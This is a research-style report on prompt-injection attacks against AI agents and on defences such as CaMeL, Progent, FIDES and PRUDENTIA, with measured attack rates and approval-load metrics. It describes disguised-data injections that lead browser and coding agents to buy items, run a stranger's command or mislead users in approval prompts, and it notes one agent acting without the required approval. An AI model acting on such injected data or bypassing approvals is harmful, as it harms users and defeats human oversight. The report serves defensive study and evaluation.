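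These attackers had some advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. Against the classifiers, for instance, the search used the confidence score from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation, since a defence that fails after a day on a cluster is not secure. This is the right standard for a claimed guarantee, but the resulting rates do not predict how often ordinary attackers will succeed. The rates also don't apply to every defence inside the model, since the strongest trained attacker against Heads of Security reached a success rate of only 10%. None of the twelve defences isolates the planner or checks labels on data, so designs that do these things need their own tests.

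### Data disguised as trusted data

Adaptive attackers can also stop using instructions. The fake emails that Choi and colleagues hid inside real ones contain no command for a filter to recognise. They work because a model only infers from context where one email in a mailbox's results ends and the next begins, whereas a program uses exact rules.

The model can mistake untrusted data for trusted data, such as a sender's name. It then continues with the user's task but uses information the attacker supplied.

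Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on agents that people already use. In one test, a user asked a browser agent to summarise product reviews. One review contained text that resembled the agent's description of a read-more button. When the agent tried to click that button, it clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict.

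Two other attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a stranger's comment on a bug report appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran the recommended command. In the second, a proposed code change came with a false record of an earlier check, and the agent accepted the change without reading the real code. The agents asked the user for approval, but they explained their requests with the same false information.

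Tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed that the weakness is common. Attacks using disguised data succeeded in 31 to 43% of cases when the models answered questions about structured data such as emails and calendars, and in 33 to 100% of cases for web pages. Imitated boundary marks often worked even when they were too inexact for any program to accept.

This makes the problem hard to fix by cleaning the text. Choi and colleagues tested a filter that removes every character that might look like a boundary. It reduced attack success on structured data to at most 3% but also damaged web addresses and file paths. As a result, the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

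### Results on AgentDojo

Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks with disguised data to AgentDojo and ran them, along with 935 ordinary injections, on agents that used GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the disguised data 49.1%. Across all the defences, the rate for ordinary injections stayed between 0.0 and 0.7%. GPT-5.2's training probably explains much of its resistance to ordinary injections, which are also the kind OpenAI tested it on. The table gives results for disguised data, and utility where Choi and colleagues report it.

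| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Basic agent loop | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier checks incoming text | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan, then follows it | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | Each field's name includes a random code | 28.7% | 83.3% |
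| CaMeL, no policies | The planner never reads untrusted text | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal | Labels and policies are also active | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | Rules limit each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels also cover untrusted data's influence on which steps run | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 new attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and sent the other 14 to a person for review. It identified the false data as the reason in only one of those 14, so a reviewer would usually have received a misleading explanation.

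IsolateGPT and CaMeL without policies fix the plan but remain vulnerable to data-flow attacks. In CaMeL, disguised data led the quarantined model to extract false values, which the planned steps then used. A test that counted only extra tool calls would have missed these successful attacks.

Random field names helped when the agent needed a particular field, because the attacker could not guess the code. They did not help when the agent processed a whole list. For example, when the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a fake transaction even though its code was wrong.

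Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover its final answer to the user, which may explain part of the loss, because many tasks end with the agent reporting what an untrusted source contains.

### The labelling bug in CaMeL

Normal CaMeL should have stopped more of these attacks than it did. Its labels are meant to follow untrusted data through the planner's program, but Choi and colleagues found that the code dropped them at one point. Applied to the email assistant, the failure would look like this:

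1. The mailbox returns an email, and the software labels its body untrusted.
2. The program asks the quarantined model to extract an address from the email, and the model returns the attacker's address.
3. The design requires the address to inherit the email's label, but the code creates it without one.
4. The policy finds no untrusted label on the address, so it allows the message to go out.

The policy and the rule for combining labels were both correct, but the running program did not follow the design. A proof about either would therefore hold only for the design. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers but did not test a corrected version of normal mode, so strict mode's 36.5% utility does not show how much utility normal mode would lose if the bug were fixed.

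A bug like this is easier to find by testing the code directly than by attacking a whole agent. The tester can give a value an untrusted label, pass it through every operation the program supports, and check the label after each one. The operations should include extraction by the quarantined model, storage in memory and error handling. The test gives the same result every time because it doesn't depend on an attack succeeding against a language model.

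Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted by default. A missing label can therefore let an attack through, which may go unnoticed for a long time. If the default were untrusted, a missing label would instead block some legitimate work, and users would soon notice.

### What zero successes can show

Strict CaMeL's zero successes in 108 attempts do not prove that its true attack success rate is zero. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the p that makes the chance equal to 5%:

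p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 108 attempts, p is about 2.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Attempts, with no successes | Highest true rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An attack success rate of 2.7% would be far too high for an agent that can make payments. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

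Even this limit depends on generous assumptions. The 108 attacks all use the same basic trick on a shared set of tasks, so they provide less information than 108 unrelated attacks would. The calculation also treats them as a random sample of the attacks the system will face. A real attacker looks for attacks the sample left out, and testing more attacks of the same kind cannot limit the success rate of a different kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

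The best reason to trust strict CaMeL is therefore its design, in which ordinary code makes the final decision. The 108 attempts can help catch obvious mistakes in that code, but they could easily miss a bug that only an unusual input triggers.

### Two tests of Progent

The results for Progent depend heavily on the choice of attack. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. Ordinary code enforces these rules, but a language model writes them and can relax them as the agent reads new data, so an attacker can try to influence that model.

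Narisetty and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's rules. To try to get the model to add a harmful action to the rules, the injections described it as a necessary step that was already authorised. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Averaged over three AgentDojo settings, standard injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

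An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to follow the injection. The averages also include the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without Progent because the small model ignored injections while reading and summarising. Excluding the workspace, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

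The test covered only eight user tasks per setting, although Narisetty and colleagues repeated it three times with similar results. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed, especially one that uses only actions the rules already permit. Their company, LaunchSafe, develops security tools based on the same approach.

Choi and colleagues' disguised data comes close to that description, and it succeeded against Progent 22.2% of the time. Their agent used a different model, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Although their attack was not designed specifically for Progent, it exposed a gap that the adaptive attack missed. Changing a value inside a permitted call was more effective than persuading a model to permit a new one.

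### Attack rates on frontier models

A designer also needs to know how often the underlying model follows injections, especially for outputs that no fixed rule protects. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

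Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average the attempts of experts and beginners, so a low rate doesn't rule out serious weaknesses. In 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition (35%), at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred best, succeeding on each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, so old attacks on weak models make a poor test set for a new defence. With small changes, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

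The measured success rate for the same model can vary greatly with the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 against an adaptive automated attacker in coding environments. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A designer should report the rate for each scenario, since an average can hide a scenario where attacks succeed within a few attempts.

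Developers have since published results for newer models. The Anthropic figures below come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the OpenAI figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Date of results | Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% |
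| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.05% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection | 3.32% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | 2.94% |

The two companies used different attackers and environments, so these figures can't establish which company's model is safer. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, which shows that the system around a model can matter as much as the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often as the direct attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Quoting only the direct rate would seriously understate the risk for an agent that reads email.

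VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card therefore can't replace an adaptive test.

Newer models also don't always resist injections better than older ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Anyone who replaces the model in an agent therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

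Gray Swan has continued its competition with newer models and scenarios, most recently in August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is also running a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to find injections that work on agents in commercial use. This tests the model, its safeguards and the surrounding code together, so it can reveal failures that separate tests of each part would miss.

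## Counting the cost in finished tasks and human approvals

Published comparisons often make secure agents look worse than they are. A secure agent fails a task if label checks block a tool call it needs, while an undefended agent gets credit for the same task as if someone had approved every payment and email. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that real products rarely let an undefended agent take such actions without approval. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads files by itself but asks the user before most other actions.

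The earlier comparison of FIDES (the labelling system) with the basic agent loop has this problem, because the basic agent never needed permission and nobody was available to help FIDES.

### Approval load and completion at k approvals

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that count the help each agent needs. Let v be the number of calls in a run that need a person's approval. For an undefended agent, v includes every consequential call, while for an agent with label checks it includes only the calls that fail the policy.

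approval load = the sum of v over all completed tasks

completion at k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ (all tasks)

The agent gets no help when k is zero, and the second measure is the ordinary utility score when k is unlimited. Both measures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every call a completed task needs.

Suppose two versions of the email assistant attempt the same five tasks:

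| Task | Approvals, undefended agent | Approvals, agent with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the user's calendar | 0 | 0 |
| Send the project summary to the manager | 1 | 0 |
| Send a reminder to each of three colleagues | 3 | 0 |
| Do the one thing a colleague's email asks for | 1 | 1 |
| Rearrange a cancelled trip | Fails after 2 | Fails after 2 |

The two measures are then:

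| Measure | Undefended agent | Agent with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval load | 0 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
| Completion with no approvals | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Completion with at most 1 approval | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Completion with unlimited approvals | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

With the same amount of help, the agent with label checks does at least as well as the undefended agent in every row. The checks seem to lower performance by 20 percentage points in the usual comparison, which sets the undefended agent's 80% against the other agent's 60% without matching the amount of help.

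Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the load because they expect a user to give up on an agent that makes no progress. So the two wasted approvals for the cancelled trip don't count, although they would still take up the user's time. An agent can also reduce its load by completing fewer tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

### A planner that knows the policies

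The FIDES planner has no information about which policies the software enforces, so it may open an untrusted email early in a task and then need approval for its remaining calls. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. Its tool descriptions identify which calls are consequential and which send data out, and the planner tracks how trusted its context is. The planner is also instructed to explain why it needs a hidden variable's contents before opening it, and to list the calls it intends to make afterwards. The code that checks the labels is unchanged, so a bad plan can cause unnecessary approval requests but cannot bypass the policy.

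When the planner has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse that text first. If the user agrees, later actions can go ahead. The planner can also read the text without asking, but then the user must approve each later call that requires a trusted context.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once or approve each of the ten calls separately.

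Endorsing the email once saves the user nine interruptions, but a mistake does more harm. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list that sends a private file to a stranger. A user who approves calls one at a time sees that call on its own, with its recipient, while a user who endorses the email has to spot the extra item when reading the list, because the trusted-action check will no longer stop the call. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the user would still be reading carefully at the eleventh prompt.

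In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA only had to show the user an answer, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement and finished with no approvals. But an injection in a calendar entry could still have made it display a false link.

PRUDENTIA has no equivalent of endorsement for secrets. Whether the agent may release private data usually depends on who will receive it, so the user approves each release separately.

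### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The table gives the average results on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks the user about every consequential call. The second agent is the same except that it asks only when a call fails a label check.

| Model and measure | Basic agent | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, completion with no approvals | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
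| GPT-4o, completion with unlimited approvals | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o, approval load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, completion with no approvals | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o3-mini, completion with unlimited approvals | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o3-mini, approval load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini, completion with no approvals | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
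| o4-mini, completion with unlimited approvals | 70.1% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini, approval load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5, completion with no approvals | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5, completion with unlimited approvals | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5, approval load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without human help as the basic agent did with unlimited help. With help, PRUDENTIA completed about 78 tasks and needed about 7 approvals, while the basic agent completed about 70 and needed 52.

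Planning around the policies seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES did, needed three times as many approvals, and cost about twice as much per task. FIDES's low number of approvals is partly misleading, because it also completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent.

WASP tests browser agents on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. Injections diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The basic agent would have needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task on average, while PRUDENTIA needed none. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth, probably because its planner never saw the injected instructions that distracted the basic agent.

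However, WASP is an easy test of planning because neither task requires the agent to read what strangers have written. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES does about equally well. AgentDojo gives better evidence that knowing the policies helps.

### How well people judge approvals

Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without human participants, assuming that a user would approve the calls a task needs and stop any that an injection caused. The second assumption looks far too optimistic.

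Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

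Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with that classifier, and the testers were not risking their own projects, but the decline over a session is still hard to dismiss. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the requested actions are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Some of those rejections must be about the quality of the plan, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people give more thought to one question about a whole task than to dozens of questions about single commands.

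*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people caught more than Anthropic's testers did. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When every action needed their approval, participants approved those seven 40% of the time. They may have done better because the prompts described each action in plain language and the sessions were short. The actions were also less extreme. One was an unrequested call to the airport, which 88% approved.

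Yan also tested whether rules set in advance would help. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that saw every prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that triggered a prompt. Yan used later recruits to fill this group, so the assignment was not fully random. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will think harder about each prompt when they see fewer of them.

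*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A system that turns a user's past approvals into standing permission could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired or rushed.

An attack can trigger an approval request during a task that normally needs none. Tasks counted as completed without approvals therefore have the policy's full guarantee only if the software refuses every call that fails a check. If the software asks the user instead, the guarantee depends on the user's answer. A designer could let users approve calendar entries but have the software refuse all payments to unknown accounts.

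Another way to reduce interruptions is to limit an agent's total activity. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and blocks anything beyond them. It also counts calls, and if the total is unusually high compared with past runs of similar tasks, it prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, so an agent can still do plenty of harm within a normal amount of activity. Du and colleagues report utility but not how many approvals people would have to give, although they suggest that an interactive product could send violations to the user.

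### Approval screens that mislead

A careful user can still make a bad decision if the approval prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

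An attacker can also influence the explanation, as Choi and colleagues' disguised data did. Ordinary code decides when PRUDENTIA must ask for approval, so an injection cannot suppress the request, but it might change what the user reads. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the design of a safer screen to future work.

Ordinary code could at least fill in the screen from the exact call and its labels, without using the model's explanation. If the email assistant were about to write to a false address for the manager, the screen could show that the address came from a stranger's email and does not match the directory. For an endorsement, the user would need to see all the text the model will receive, including any that an email program would normally hide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds the agent's earlier steps and their combined effect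 to the screen, because an action that looks harmless alone can complete a harmful sequence.

### What deployed agents do

As of late 2026, most large vendors' agents rely on approval prompts, a second model that reviews actions, or both. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that its Work agent asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. ChatGPT may ask for confirmation or refuse, depending on the settings, and users can turn off the prompts for some apps.

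Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, while a classifier checks most other actions. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending out sensitive data, deploying to production and deleting cloud storage in bulk. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier's input excludes tool results, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Users can also write rules that always block a given command, but these rules match the command itself and do not track where its data came from.

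Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. OpenAI's Codex shows the effect of a reviewing model more clearly, because its review mode reduced the injection success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

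Users can find it hard to tell who decides whether an action is approved. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model inferred consent from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode took actions in its remote browser that needed permission elsewhere, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that this mode is no longer available.

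A few products enforce information-flow rules in code. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES had become part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. FIDES is experimental and off by default, and developers can choose whether a failed check blocks the call or prompts the user for approval. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The experiment so far covers only selected tools. When a call would share data more widely, the approval screen can show who would gain access.

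GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on software projects, goes further by filtering content in public projects by default. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that ordinary code labels each comment or bug report by its author's role in the project, then removes anything below a set level before the model reads it. The default level admits content from the project's owners, members and collaborators.

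Maintainers can endorse a stranger's bug report by adding a label the project has chosen for this purpose. According to GitHub's documentation, a project can also count a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart as an endorsement. Reacting takes almost no effort, but a maintainer who only means to thank someone could accidentally let an injection through. The filter also does not yet stop an agent from copying private data into a public project, because GitHub tracks the secrecy labels but does not enforce them.
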